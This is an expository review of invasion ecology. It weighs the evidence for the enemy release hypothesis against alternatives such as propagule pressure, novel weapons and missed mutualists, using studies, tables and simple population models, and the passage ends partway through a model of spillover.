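Meijer, Schilthuizen and colleagues suspected that earlier reviews gave inconsistent results because they combined very different organisms. Their 2016 paper, *A review and meta-analysis of the enemy release hypothesis*, therefore covers only plants and the insects that eat them, using 68 datasets on more than 700 plant species. The results still depended on the measurement and the type of survey.

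| Measurement | Native and introduced plants in the same place | The same plants in both ranges |
|---|---|---|
| Number of insect species | Significantly more on native plants | More at home in all 11 datasets, but the pooled difference was not significant |
| Number of individual insects | No significant difference | Significantly more at home |
| Damage | No significant difference | More at home in all four datasets |

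The right-hand column is less reliable than it looks, because most biogeographic datasets covered a single plant species and the pooling method required at least two. The pooled figures for insect species and for individual insects each rest on four datasets, and Meijer and colleagues could not pool the damage figures.

Some researchers think introduced plants have fewer insect species because most plant-eating insects are specialists. Most of these specialists stay behind when a plant is introduced elsewhere, and few local specialists can switch to it. Those that do switch face little competition, so they may become numerous. This would explain why introduced plants can have fewer insect species but about as many insects.

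Field surveys of leaves have also given conflicting answers. In *The great escape* (2023), Xirocostas, Ollerton and colleagues compared 16 herbaceous plants at five sites in Europe, where the plants are native, and seven in Australia, where they are introduced. For consistency, Xirocostas made all of the roughly 11,600 damage estimates herself, by eye, and checked a sample against digital measurements. The team estimated that the plants suffered 6.55 times as much leaf damage in Europe, with a 95% confidence interval from about 3 to 14 times. All 16 species tended to suffer more damage in Europe, but the difference was statistically significant for only half.

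Xirocostas and colleagues also found no evidence that release was related to how much of Australia each species occupied. If release were the main cause of spread, species with more release should on average have spread further. But widespread plants are exposed to more kinds of insects, which would weaken their release and could mask such a pattern. With only 16 species, the test could easily miss a moderate relationship in either direction.

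Xu and colleagues (2020), in *A global analysis of enemy release and its variation with latitude*, used data on 1,098 plant species and also found less leaf damage on introduced plants than on native ones. The difference was significant only for woody plants, whereas the sevenfold difference between Europe and Australia came from herbaceous ones, so plant type alone is not enough to predict where release will occur. The two studies are not directly comparable, though, because Xu and colleagues combined comparisons between ranges with comparisons within communities.

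Researchers can study introduced plants that have not spread by looking in botanical gardens. Ivison, van Kleunen and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Native, Non-Naturalised Plants Suffer Less Herbivory Than Native Plants*, surveyed herbivore damage on 2,752 species in 15 European gardens. They divided the introduced plants into *naturalised* species, which have established themselves in the wild in the garden's country, and species that have not. If low damage helps plants to naturalise, the naturalised species should have the least damage.

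Introduced species that had never naturalised suffered less leaf damage than native plants, while naturalised species suffered about as much as the natives. Ivison and colleagues suggest that introduced plants may lose their release from enemies as they become common. This may be right, but they found no clear difference when they compared the two introduced groups directly. It is safer to conclude that the naturalised species showed no sign of more release than the others than to conclude that they had less.

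Two experiments with mixed plantings also found that introduced plants did well without escaping insects. Allen and colleagues (2021) set up 160 experimental plant communities, in which introduced plants became dominant even though they accumulated more herbivores than the native plants did. *No release for the wicked* reports on 61 species that researchers grew in shared gardens for three years. The invasive species suffered more insect damage than the native species or the non-invasive introduced species.

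### What happens when researchers remove the enemies

Surveys cannot show what would happen to a population without its enemies, so researchers have to keep the enemies away with cages, pesticides or sterilised soil and measure how the species responds. The best design does this in both the native and the introduced range. If enemies suppress a species at home but not abroad, removing them should help it a great deal at home and very little abroad. If removal helps equally in both places, new enemies have replaced the old ones.

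The increase in the nodding thistle's population growth mentioned in the first section comes from a mathematical model. Jongejans, Sheppard and Shea (2006), in *What controls the population dynamics of the invasive thistle Carduus nutans*, collected data on survival, growth and seed production in three French populations and used them to calculate each population's yearly multiplication factor, λ. A population grows if λ is above 1 and shrinks if it is below 1, and all three were below 1. When the researchers removed the losses to seed-eating insects from the model, λ rose by an average of 166%.

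A population with a λ of 0.8, for example, shrinks by a fifth each year. An increase of 166% raises λ to 2.13, so the population more than doubles each year. The net growth rate *r* from the first section, which is the natural logarithm of λ, rises from −0.22 to 0.76. Deleting the effects of summer drought and sheep damage raised λ by only 51%. Insects had a large effect because the thistle flowers once and then dies, so seed production is an important part of its growth rate.

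The model supports the assumption that enemies keep thistle numbers down at home. It does not show how much of the thistle's success abroad is due to their absence. It also does not show how fast thistle numbers would grow in a French field without insects, where crowding would eventually slow growth. Woodburn and Sheppard, in *The demography of Carduus nutans as a native and an alien weed*, found at least 100 times as many thistle seeds in the soil under Australian populations as under European ones, as we would expect if seed-eaters were missing. But Australian seeds germinated in all seasons, while European seeds germinated mostly in spring and autumn, so climate may have contributed too. Many more seedlings also died in Australia, where they grew more densely, which kept much of the extra seed from producing adult plants.

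The bull thistle (*Cirsium vulgare*), a related plant, shows that local insects can replace the enemies a species has left behind. It was also introduced to North America, and it may have lost many of its European enemies. But according to Schultz and colleagues (2017), earlier studies suggest that native insects suppress it in an area where it remains scarce. *Native insect herbivory limits population growth rate of a non-native thistle* (Eckberg, Tenhumberg and Louda, 2014) is one of these studies.

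Experiments in both the native and introduced ranges are rare. One of the clearest involves *Clidemia hirta*, a shrub native to Costa Rica and invasive in Hawaii. Researchers sprayed some plants with fungicide, some with insecticide and some with both. *Escape from natural enemies depends on the enemies, the invader, and competition* (Lucero, Mahdavi Arab and colleagues, 2020) summarises the results for plants in the forest understorey. In Costa Rica, survival rose by 19% with fungicide, 12% with insecticide and 41% with both. In Hawaii, the sprays had no effect on survival. Enemy release predicts this pattern, and the 41% figure suggests that a study of insects alone would have missed most of the effect. But Colautti and colleagues note that the treatments made a significant difference only in the understorey, not in open habitats.

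Cheatgrass (*Bromus tectorum*) is an annual grass from Eurasia and northern Africa that now dominates at least 650,000 km² of the Great Basin, a desert region in the western United States. Rodents eat its seeds in both its native range and the Great Basin. In *Enemy release from the effects of generalist granivores*, Lucero, Schaffner and colleagues (2019) tested whether rodents limit the grass in both regions. At four sites in Iran and five in the Great Basin, they buried 100 cheatgrass seeds in each of two kinds of wire cage, one closed and one with a hole large enough for a rodent. They added no seeds to other closed cages, to check how many plants came up from seeds already in the soil. A year later they counted the plants.

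| Place | Plants per closed cage | Plants per open cage | Reduction where rodents could enter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iran (native range) | 25.6 | 10.4 | 59% |
| Great Basin (introduced range) | 11.2 | 11.0 | No significant effect |

Rodents prevented more than half of potential cheatgrass plants from establishing in Iran, but almost none in the Great Basin. In a separate test with trays of seed, rodents in the Great Basin generally avoided cheatgrass and ate the seeds of native grasses, while those in western Asia did not avoid it. So a species can escape even common generalist enemies if those enemies prefer other food.

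The middle columns of the table show that, with rodents present, about as many plants established in Iran as in the Great Basin. Something else, such as the dry climate, must have kept the number down in the American cages. Release from rodents therefore did not give cheatgrass a better start than it has in Iran, but it may have given it an advantage over neighbouring American plants, whose seeds the rodents do eat. The experiment covered one year and only the first stage of life, at sites with few invasive plants. It is good evidence that cheatgrass escaped from rodents, but it does not show how much of the invasion this explains.

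The benefits of escape can also depend on which enemy researchers remove. In the 2020 study, Lucero and colleagues grew common tansy, a European plant that is invasive in the United States, alongside Canada goldenrod, an American plant that is invasive in Europe. They sprayed half of the plots in Germany, Hungary and Montana with insecticide. They also grew both species in greenhouses, in live and in sterilised soil. In its introduced range, tansy escaped the harm that insects did at home, though this depended on whether goldenrod grew beside it. It did not escape harmful soil organisms. Goldenrod escaped the soil organisms but not the insects. A study of only insects or only soil organisms would therefore have found enemy release in just one of the two species.

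Sometimes a plant does escape its enemies, but the escape explains only a small part of its success. Colautti and colleagues discuss an experiment on black cherry, an American tree that is invasive in Europe. Soil pathogens harmed its seedlings at home but not in the introduced range. But the seedlings also grew more than twice as well in soil from the introduced range, whether or not the researchers had sterilised it, so the soil seems to have helped them in some way unrelated to pathogens. In another experiment, introduced European beachgrass had fewer harmful nematodes (microscopic worms) around its roots, but sterilising the soil showed that this did not affect germination, survival or growth.

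### A test that includes harmless species

If enemy release explains why only some introduced species become invasive, the invasive ones should benefit from it more. Dawson, Bottini and colleagues (2014), in *Little evidence for release from herbivores as a driver of plant invasiveness*, tested this in Bern, Switzerland. They grew 29 species in pots: 14 native, eight introduced but not invasive, and seven invasive. They treated half of the plants with pesticides and left the others exposed to insects, slugs and snails. If the invasive species had already escaped these animals, pesticides should help them little but make the other two groups grow noticeably larger.

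The raw damage figures partly fit this prediction. Without pesticides, 20% of the leaves on native species were damaged, compared with 13% on invasive species, but harmless introduced species had the least damage, at 7%. The difference between native and invasive species was no longer significant after Dawson and colleagues accounted for plant size, because larger plants had a smaller share of damaged leaves. This correction is open to question, since some plants may have grown large because insects ate less of them.

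The results for growth do not have this problem. Pesticides made the plants heavier on average, but they helped all three groups about equally. This counts against the idea that the invasive species had a special advantage, although the test could detect only large differences. Pesticides added about 1.1 g per plant on average, while fertiliser added between 11 and 23 g. The average plant in each group weighed between 15 and 49 g, depending on the group and on whether it had received fertiliser. If the local animals were eating so little, no group could have gained much by escaping them.

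The experiment was also limited because it lasted one season and measured weight, not population growth. Pesticides do not exclude fungal diseases, and seed-eaters could not affect the outcome because the researchers harvested the plants young, after 12 weeks. All the aphids were generalists, so we can learn little about specialists from the results. Even so, by including harmless introduced species, Dawson and colleagues could address a question that most of the other experiments could not.

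### If every introduced species loses enemies

Such comparisons are needed because of an objection by Colautti and colleagues, who argue that practically every introduced species loses some of its enemies, whether or not it later spreads. A few founders are unlikely to carry all the parasites of the population they came from, and infected individuals may die on the journey. Many parasites need several host species to complete their life cycle and cannot establish where one is missing. Zebra mussels travel as floating larvae, which may lack the parasites that live in adults.

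All this happens both to species that become pests and to species that die out or remain rare. So finding that an invader has fewer enemies than it had at home is not evidence that it spread because of the loss. In the Australian survey, all 16 plants tended to have less damage than in Europe, but only six are on the Weeds Australia list of invasive species. When Colautti and colleagues wrote their review, they found no studies that tested enemy release in harmless introduced species.

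In a 2003 study, Mitchell and Power compared the fungi and viruses on 473 plant species in their native and introduced ranges. The number of pathogens was related to how invasive or noxious government reports considered the plants to be, which is some evidence that the amount of release matters. But Colautti and colleagues point out that governments often define "invasive" and "noxious" poorly and use the terms inconsistently. The comparison also has the usual problems of counting enemies across a whole native range.

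An introduced species can even benefit from an enemy it brings along. American signal crayfish carried a fungal parasite to Europe, where the parasite wiped out most native crayfish populations. In Britain, a virus that harms red squirrels more than grey squirrels seems to have helped the greys replace the reds. Both invaders might have spread more slowly if they had left their diseases behind.

Enemy release can still be important even if it happens in every introduction, because its effects can differ greatly if some species have much more to gain from it. Colautti and colleagues describe two ways a species can gain. In *regulatory release*, the species had weak defences against an enemy that limited its numbers, so losing that enemy immediately improves its survival or reproduction. In *compensatory release*, the species was already well defended and the enemy did little harm. The species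 then benefits by shifting resources from defence to growth, which may take generations of evolution. This benefit is small if the defences used few resources.

### Why one missing ingredient can cancel the rest

Brian and Catford (2023), in *A mechanistic framework of enemy release*, generalize this reasoning. They propose that the effect of release on an introduced species is the product of three factors: enemy impact, enemy diversity and host adaptation. These are roughly how much harm the enemies do, how many kinds the species has escaped, and how far its own traits have adjusted to take advantage of the change.

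Because the factors are multiplied rather than added, a high value for one cannot make up for a low value for another. The invented species below have a score from 0 to 1 for each factor, where 1 is the most favourable for release.

| Invented species | Enemy impact | Enemy diversity | Host adaptation | Average | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: middling on every factor | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.22 |
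| B: lost many enemies, but they did little harm | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.9 | 0.63 | 0.04 |
| C: lost very few of its harmful enemies | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.9 | 0.62 | 0.04 |
| D: lost many harmful enemies, but cannot take advantage | 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.63 | 0.04 |

Species A has the lowest average but about five times the benefit of any other. The invented animal from the first section lost 0.5 individuals per head to enemies each year. If the product is the share of those deaths that release prevents, 24 founders become about 208 animals after 20 years with species A's scores, but fewer than 40 with the scores of B, C or D.

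A survey that counts only enemy species would rank B and D above A, since they have lost the most. Brian and Catford's scheme can therefore answer Colautti's objection. Nearly all introduced species may score well on enemy diversity, but only a few may also have had harmful enemies and be able to benefit from losing them. Food probably limited the brown tree snake in its native range, so it may resemble species B.

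Brian and Catford also list seven conditions that change the three factors:

- the time since introduction
- the supply of resources
- how closely the species is related to native ones
- how far the host and its enemies are out of step in time
- the number of introductions
- the type of enemy
- the strength of the trade-off between growth and defence

One study found that over 80% of meta-analyses had not considered ecological conditions that can alter the results. Studies of different factors under different conditions could easily disagree without any of them being wrong.

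The scheme explains the mixed evidence well, but it may be flexible enough to explain almost any result. If each of the seven conditions were simply high or low, there would be 128 combinations. Even the 691 measurements in the largest compilation, spread evenly, would provide only five or six for each. A supporter could therefore blame almost any failed test on unsuitable conditions. To test the scheme, researchers would have to measure the three factors first, predict which species will benefit most, and then check whether those species grow fastest.

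Colautti and colleagues suggested comparing several introduced populations of the same species, some dense and some sparse, as a practical first step. Spotted knapweed, a European plant that is invasive in North America, would be a good candidate. When researchers sterilised soil from different native and introduced populations, the change in the plants' weight ranged from a 24% loss to a 900% gain. They did not check whether the plant was most abundant where soil organisms harmed it least. If it was not, even large differences in enemy release would have little effect on how common the plant becomes.

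## How often do introductions explode, and what else explains it?

Most introduced species never become invasive, but the share that do is often well above the one in 100 that ecologists long used as a rule of thumb. Losing enemies is only one of several explanations for why some species spread and others do not. Most of the other explanations could hold even if a species had brought all its enemies with it.

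### The tens rule

A species must pass several stages to become invasive. People transport it, it gets into the wild, it *establishes* by forming a self-sustaining population, and it spreads. The *tens rule, which the British ecologist Mark Williamson developed in the 1980s and 1990s, predicts that about 10% of species pass each stage. Of 1,000 species that people bring to a country, about 100 would reach the wild, ten would establish and one would become a pest. Williamson accepted anything from 5% to 20% per stage, so over three stages the rule allows anything from one species in 8,000 to one in 125.

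Even so, the rule often fails. Jeschke, Gómez Aparicio and colleagues (2012), in *Support for major hypotheses in invasion biology is uneven and declining*, found that only 28% of 74 tests supported it. It fails most clearly for vertebrates. Of the vertebrate species that people moved between Europe and North America, about half established, and about half of those spread. Roughly one in four therefore became invasive, where the rule predicts one in 100. Jeschke (2008), in *Across islands and continents, mammals are more successful invaders than birds*, found that mammals and birds both greatly exceed the rule's predictions worldwide. Ferreira, Callahan and colleagues (2012), in *Global assessment of establishment success for amphibian and reptile invaders*, collected records of successful and failed introductions, and found that amphibians established in 56% of them and reptiles in 47%.

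Plants come closer to the rule. Pfadenhauer and Bradley (2024), in *Quantifying vulnerability to plant invasion across global ecosystems*, tested it with a database of 9,501 established and 2,924 invasive plants. According to NE CASC's summary, *Revisiting the “Tens Rule”* (2024), between 17% and 25% of established plants become invasive on average, so a "twenties rule" would be more accurate. The figure was 7.2% on some mainlands and 33% on tropical islands. It was 11.1% in the north-eastern United States and neighbouring Canadian provinces, so the old rule works well there. Williamson had based the old rule on small groups of species in Britain and Australia.

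The latest official counts come from IPBES, an intergovernmental body that assesses research on biodiversity. Its *Summary for policymakers of the thematic assessment of invasive alien species* (Roy, Pauchard and colleagues, 2023) reports more than 37,000 established introduced species worldwide, with about 200 new ones a year. Studies have found harm from more than 3,500 of them. That is about 9.5%, close to the tens rule's 10%, but the share varies widely between groups. IPBES's *Invasive alien species data on trends and impacts* puts the invasive share at 6% for plants, 11% for microbes, 14% for vertebrates and 22% for invertebrates.

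These shares are probably too low, because a species counts as invasive only if someone has documented its harm. IPBES lists 1,061 invasive plants, a little over a third of the number in Pfadenhauer and Bradley's database. Part of the gap between 6% and 20% therefore comes from disagreement about which plants to call invasive.

The share also depends on how long ago the species arrived. *Time since Introduction, Seed Mass, and Genome Size Predict Successful Invaders* (Schmidt and Drake, 2011) covers 7,866 ornamental plants grown in Hawaii between 1840 and 1999. Of these, 5.3% had established in the wild and 1.8% had become weeds. But among the 815 species introduced more than 80 years earlier, 31% had established and 11% were weeds. Some of the newer plants probably need more time. But gardeners may also have planted the older species more widely, so we cannot assume that the newer ones will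 catch up.

### How many founders arrive

Some species may succeed simply because people bring them in larger numbers or more often. A small group can die out by bad luck even in a place that suits it, for example if a storm kills the few breeding females. Later shipments give the species more chances.

The invented animal from the first section can show how much this matters. It has *b* = 1.2 births per head per year, and *d* deaths. Let *q* be the chance that one animal's line of descent eventually dies out. The next event in that animal's life is either its death or a birth, and a birth leaves two lines that must both die out. This gives

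*q* = *d*/(*b* + *d*) + *b*/(*b* + *d*) × *q*²

If births exceed deaths, the solution is *q* = *d*/*b*. For *N* founders, the chance that all their lines die out is (*d*/*b*)^*N*.

| Founders | Chance of failure, a fifth of enemy deaths lifted (*d* = 1.1) | Chance of failure, all enemy deaths lifted (*d* = 0.7) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92% | 58% |
| 5 | 65% | 7% |
| 10 | 42% | 0.5% |
| 24 | 12% | Almost zero |
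| 50 | 1% | Almost zero |

Fifty founders with weak release are nearly as safe as ten founders with full release, so a big shipment can partly make up for the presence of enemies. But if deaths equal or exceed births, every group in this model eventually dies out, however large it is. The model ignores the difficulty of finding mates, an Allee effect that would make small groups fail more often than it predicts.

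Propagule pressure therefore does not require missing enemies, and some ecologists have considered it the only generally strong predictor of invasion success. For example, according to *What Magnitude Are Observed Non-Target Impacts from Weed Biocontrol?*, insects and other enemies that scientists release against weeds establish 61% of the time, partly because scientists release large numbers of them. But scientists also choose species that are likely to survive in the new climate and have plenty of the target weed to eat, so the number released cannot explain the whole difference between 61% and 10%.

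The same problem affects most evidence on propagule pressure. People tend to import hardy and useful species, which might have done well from a single shipment. Guam's brown tree snakes and Austin's rabbits are among the clear exceptions, since both began with few founders.

### Spare resources and fast growth

In undisturbed vegetation, the resident plants take up much of the available light, water and nutrients. Fire or ploughing kills some of them and frees the resources they were using, while fertiliser can add more nutrients than the residents can absorb. Either change gives an introduced plant's seedlings a better chance, whether or not the plant has lost any enemies.

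The evidence for this is uneven. In forest understoreys, invasive plants do better where there is more light, but studies have not found the same link with other resources. In the Bern experiment from the previous section, fertiliser added at least ten times as much weight per plant as pesticides did. That shows how much plants need nutrients, but native plants can use fertiliser too. Roy and colleagues conclude that changes in land use increasingly help introduced species to establish and spread. But Jeschke and colleagues cite a review in which the data on plants only weakly supported the idea that disturbance promotes invasion. This idea is hard to test in the field because roads, farms and building sites bring in seeds as well as creating bare ground.

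Plants that grow fast on rich soil may also have more to gain from losing their enemies. Blumenthal and colleagues (2009) found that European plants from rich soil had more diseases at home and left more of them behind when they reached the United States. In these plants, spare resources and enemy release could reinforce each other.

A newcomer may also spread because of its own traits, even if it has not escaped its enemies. An *ideal weed* flowers early, makes many seeds and tolerates a wide range of conditions. *A conceptual classification scheme of invasion science* groups this idea with others about traits that help a species invade whichever community it enters. But if these traits were enough by themselves, the species should also be common on disturbed ground at home, so they cannot easily explain a plant that is scarce there and spreads explosively elsewhere.

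Schmidt and Drake used plant traits and time since introduction to classify Hawaii's ornamental plants, and report an accuracy of nearly 90%. But so few of the plants were weeds that calling every plant harmless would have been right 98% of the time. A test that correctly identified 90% of the weeds and 90% of the other plants would flag about 127 of Hawaii's 141 weeds, along with about 770 plants that had not become weeds. Only about one in seven of the flagged plants would be a weed, though the test could still help people decide which plants to check more closely.

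Which traits help an introduced species also depends on the place. In very cold or dry regions, introduced trees succeed when they resemble the native trees, probably because few growth strategies work there. Such patterns are weaker near shipping ports, where human activity can obscure them. *Plant invasion and naturalization are influenced by genome size* (2024) found that human assistance and the plants' own strategies both contribute to invasion, and that their influence changes with each stage.

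### New weapons and lost defences

Some invaders may succeed because they harm their new neighbours in a way those neighbours have never experienced. The best-known examples of these *novel weapons* are chemicals that plants release into the soil. Plants in the native range have had many generations to evolve tolerance to them. Callaway and Aschehoug (2000) tested this by growing diffuse knapweed, a Eurasian plant invasive in North America, in pots with grasses from both regions. The knapweed harmed the American grasses much more than their close Eurasian relatives, apparently because of chemicals from its roots.

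This explanation depends on neighbours that have no experience of the invader, rather than on missing enemies. The brown tree snake similarly benefited from birds that did not flee. However, this explanation can be hard to distinguish from enemy release. If a chemical that poisons native plants also repels native insects, the invader will suffer less damage, and researchers surveying the plants would record that as enemy release.

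Blossey and Nötzold's 1995 hypothesis, the *evolution of increased competitive ability*, does depend on missing enemies. It is the evolutionary form of compensatory release, in which, once their enemies are gone, plants that put less into defence and more into growth leave more offspring.

Researchers can test for this trade-off by growing seeds from both ranges side by side. Plants from the introduced range should be larger and suffer more when insects from the native range attack them. Felker-Quinn and colleagues combined such studies in 2013 and found that invasive plants had often evolved, but there was little support for the trade-off. Evolution in a new range can have other causes, as the cane toads show.

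### What holds newcomers back

Elton thought that communities with many species resist invaders better than those with few. If the native plants use the light and soil in many different ways, they leave less for a newcomer. Jeschke and colleagues reviewed 129 tests of this idea, and only 29% supported it, though the share was 55% in marine habitats. Many of the tests compared the number of native species at a site with the number of introduced ones. A site with good soil and plenty of rain may have many of both, which would hide any resistance.

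Native species can also resist an invader without being especially diverse. A 2026 meta-analysis by Sheppard and colleagues found that competition from natives had the strongest effect, followed by herbivores, while soil enemies had no consistent effect. The soil result fits the experiments on tansy and goldenrod, in which only one of the two plants escaped harmful soil organisms abroad.

If competition usually limits a plant's spread more than anything else does, a plant could lose all its old herbivores and still fail to spread through dense native vegetation. Clearing that vegetation might help it more than losing its enemies did. Thellung may therefore have been right in 1915 to rank missing competitors first. The Argentine ant also seems to fit this pattern, since other ants limited it both at home and in the parts of the United States that fire ants had already occupied.

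Introduced species can lose helpers as well as enemies. A plant may leave behind the insects that pollinate it, the animals that spread its seeds and the microbes that feed its roots. Ecologists have paid much less attention to this than to the loss of enemies. In *Advancing the missed mutualist hypothesis*, Moles, Dalrymple and colleagues (2022) searched a database of scientific papers and found 1,084 that mentioned "enemy release" and three that mentioned missed mutualists.

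Moles and colleagues then combined studies that had counted pollinators or seed dispersers in the same way in both ranges. At home, plants had 1.9 times as many partner species and 2.3 times as many interactions with them per unit of time. These averages come from only eight and nine plant species respectively, but seven species in each comparison had more at home. Silver wattle, for example, had 8.6 times as many interactions per minute with seed dispersers in Australia, where it is native, as in Portugal. Xirocostas and colleagues, whose survey found much less leaf damage on European plants in Australia, reported in 2024 that introduced plants lose pollinators too.

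Such a loss can cancel the benefit of release. The example plant in the first section sheds 1,000 seeds and leaves five successors if 99.5% of the seeds fail. If a lack of pollinators cuts its output to 200 seeds, it leaves one successor at the same failure rate, and the population stops growing. Some species do well anyway. Lodgepole pine is highly invasive, even though its seedlings gained twice as much weight with microbes from their native range as with those from the introduced range.

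Roy and colleagues note that an introduced species may also stay scarce for a long time and then multiply when people introduce an animal that spreads its seeds, or remove a competitor.

### How six hypotheses have fared

Jeschke and colleagues collected 371 tests of six hypotheses from papers available in 2010. They judged all the tests of a hypothesis by the same criteria, because researchers who define a hypothesis differently sometimes draw opposite conclusions from similar results. A test counted against a hypothesis if it had enough data to find an effect but found none. For each hypothesis, they then compared roughly the earlier half of the studies with the later half.

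| Hypothesis | Tests | Share in support | Fall in support, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invaders help other species to invade ("invasional meltdown") | 30 | 77% | 41 |
| Novel weapons | 23 | 74% | 25 |
| Enemy release | 106 | 54% | 10 |
| Diverse communities resist invaders | 129 | 29% | 5 |
| Tens rule | 74 | 28% | 10 |
| Islands are easier to invade than continents | 9 | 11% | 25 |

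Enemy release did moderately well, and its support fell less than that of the two hypotheses above it. But 75 of its 106 tests measured only whether introduced species had fewer enemies or less damage. Another 22 measured whether introduced species benefited from the absence of enemies, and nine compared invasive species with harmless introduced ones. The 54% is therefore better evidence about the loss of enemies than about whether that loss causes invasions.

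The other scores also need careful interpretation. All 23 tests of novel weapons involved land plants. Most tests of the island hypothesis involved birds, so its low score does not conflict with Pfadenhauer and Bradley's finding that plants become invasive especially often on tropical islands. The table counts tests, not effect sizes, so a hypothesis with 77% support is not necessarily more important than one with 54%.

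The overall decline was statistically significant, although several hypotheses had been tested too few times to compare their declines reliably. Jeschke and colleagues suggest two likely reasons for the decline. Journals may prefer results that support a new idea and become interested in contrary results only once the idea is well known. Researchers also tend to notice an effect first in a species where it is unusually strong, then look for it in similar species, and only later test it more widely. In either case, the early studies would have exaggerated the support, so the later ones would be a better guide.

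### The introductions nobody recorded

A similar bias affects the base rates, because people notice the introductions that succeed. *Diversity of introduced terrestrial flatworms in the Iberian Peninsula* notes that in most cases "we simply have no knowledge of the unsuccessful introductions". A flatworm that dies in a flowerpot, for example, leaves no record.

Unrecorded failures may explain part of the high success rate of vertebrates. Ferreira and colleagues had 206 records of amphibians that established and 165 of amphibians that failed. For the true success rate to be 10%, the records would have to be missing nearly 1,700 more failures. That is a lot, but a few frogs that escape and die could easily go unnoticed. The figures for Hawaii's garden plants are less prone to this problem, because Schmidt and Drake started from a list of what people grew and then checked which species had spread.

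The explanations for success have the same weakness. Researchers can compare a plant's helpers in two ranges only if the plant established in both, so Moles and colleagues had no data on plants that died out for lack of a pollinator. Losing helpers may therefore have a larger effect than the study's averages suggest. Likewise, a survey of enemy release would rarely include an introduced species that lost nearly all its enemies and still died out.

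Rabbits in Australia are an exception, because researchers have traced many of the failed introductions. Without the records of more than 90 earlier importations, the outcome of Austin's shipment would look normal for two dozen rabbits landed on a new continent.

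## Do enemies catch up, and can people bring them in?

Enemies often catch up with an introduced species, after anything from a few years to centuries, but the species does not always become scarcer when they do. A fast-growing plant can feed large numbers of insects and fungi and still dominate, and those enemies may harm its neighbours more than they harm the plant itself. People have also brought in enemies on purpose, which has at least partly controlled about two-thirds of the weeds targeted and satisfactorily controlled fewer than a third of the insect pests.

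### How an introduced species gains enemies

Ecologists call this process *enemy accumulation*. An enemy from the native range may arrive later, for example in another shipment of the same plant. Dickie, Allen and Waller (2025), in *When the novelty wears off*, call this co-invasion and suggest that it is most common where the two ranges are close or the plant is often traded. Enemies that already live in the introduced range may also start to attack the plant. Some generalists do so immediately, while other enemies must first learn to recognise it as food or evolve the ability to use it. A plant with close relatives among the native plants is more exposed, because the enemies of those relatives need less adaptation to attack it.

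The fall armyworm, an American moth whose caterpillars eat maize, gained both old and new enemies when it invaded Africa. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Plant–Insect Interactions in Biological Invasions*, describe a study that found pathogens from the moth's native range within three years of the invasion, as well as others that had spread from African moths. Other species keep their advantage for longer. Over ten years in which introduced *Trachemys* turtles lived alongside native turtles, researchers found leeches on the introduced turtles only one-eighteenth as often as on the native ones.

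### Does release fade with time?

Hawkes (2007), in *Are invaders moving targets?*, combined published comparisons of plants introduced at different times. The introduced plants at first suffered less damage from herbivores and pathogens, but this advantage disappeared over time. Dickie and colleagues infer from her analysis that release may last as little as 50 years. According to Xirocostas and colleagues, she found that release was stronger in plants introduced less than 50 years ago, and that those introduced 50 to 200 years ago suffered about as much from herbivores as the same species did at home.

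Some plants seem to keep their advantage for much longer. Hawkes also grew native and introduced species of *Senecio* (ragworts and groundsels) together in a British garden. The introduced species had fewer aphids and diseases than the natives, although some had been in the country for more than 300 years. But release varied more from year to year in these older arrivals.

*No release for the wicked* found that insect damage in the three-year garden experiment on 61 species was greater on species that had arrived earlier and on those with larger introduced ranges. Older arrivals have usually spread further, which makes the two effects hard to separate, so the greater damage need not mean that local insects have adapted to them.

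Xirocostas and colleagues found no significant link between time since arrival and enemy release in 16 European plants in Australia, though a sample that small could miss one. They also dated each plant's arrival from its earliest Australian record, but it may have reached the surveyed sites decades later. An earlier study of 35 species found no effect of time on damage either.

All these studies compare species that arrived at different times, instead of following one species through time. People also introduced different kinds of plants in different periods, such as crop weeds with early farming and garden plants more recently. *Biotic resistance or introduction bias?* (Sheppard and Schurr, 2019) reports that the performance of immigrant plants decreases with residence time over millennia. Native competitors and enemies may have adapted to the older arrivals, but a change in what people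 introduced could produce a similar pattern. Resurveying the same populations every few decades would be a better test.

### Long lags and sudden collapses

Some introduced species stay scarce for a long time before they spread. In 1995, the German ecologist Ingo Kowarik found that 184 introduced tree and shrub species in Brandenburg, the region around Berlin, first spread on their own an average of 147 years after people introduced them. Part of this delay is the time that trees take to mature.

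Steady growth can also look like a lag. If a fifth of the deaths caused by enemies are removed, the invented animal from the first section has a net growth rate of 0.1. It then takes 60 years to grow from 24 individuals to 10,000, but only another 23 to reach 100,000. If nobody notices the species until there are 10,000 of them, it will seem to have been dormant for 60 years, even though its growth rate never changed.

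In other cases, a plant starts to spread only after something in its new environment changes. People planted Asian fig trees in Florida for decades without seeing seedlings, because each species of fig depends on its own species of wasp for pollination. Once the right wasps arrived, some of the figs began to spread. A plant loses most of its old enemies on the day it arrives, so enemy release alone cannot explain why it starts to spread a century later.

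Booms can also end without human help. Canadian waterweed blocked canals and rivers in Britain in the 1850s and 1860s, then declined, and nobody has established why. For a 2012 study, researchers revisited 150 sites in New Zealand where Argentine ants had lived. The ants had disappeared from 40% of them, and the researchers estimated that a population lasted about 14 years on average. Disease is one possible cause. Li and colleagues note that the ants lost many of their microbes during their invasions and gained new ones in the United States and New Zealand, but this doesn't show that the new microbes killed the colonies.

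The evidence is much better for the tawny crazy ant, a South American species that forms supercolonies in the southern United States. Edward LeBrun and colleagues reported in 2022 that every Texan population they monitored declined once it had a fungal parasite, and that 62% of the infected populations vanished. They then put infected ants into healthy populations, which also crashed. Because the researchers introduced the parasite themselves, coincidence is unlikely. The parasite probably spread more easily because workers in a supercolony move freely between nests and share food.

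### How shared enemies can hurt the neighbours more

Dickie and colleagues argue that many successful invasive plants do not need to escape their enemies. These plants grow fast and invest little in defence, so generalist insects and fungi multiply on them. The plants regrow what they lose, but the enemies also attack nearby native plants, many of which grow too slowly to recover in this way. Ecologists call this movement of enemies *spillover*. When one species harms another by increasing their shared enemies, ecologists call the effect *apparent competition*, because the two species appear to compete for food or space.

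Dickie and colleagues show how little this requires with a Lotka–Volterra model, a standard way to model populations that eat or compete with each other. Their model has a native plant, an invader and enemies that attack both, but the two plants do not compete. The native grows slowly but has a high carrying capacity, which is the number of plants the land can support. The invader grows fast but has a lower carrying capacity.

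Suppose the yearly growth per plant, before any losses to enemies, is

native: 0.2 × (1 − *N*/1,000)

invader: 1.0 × (1 − *I*/500)

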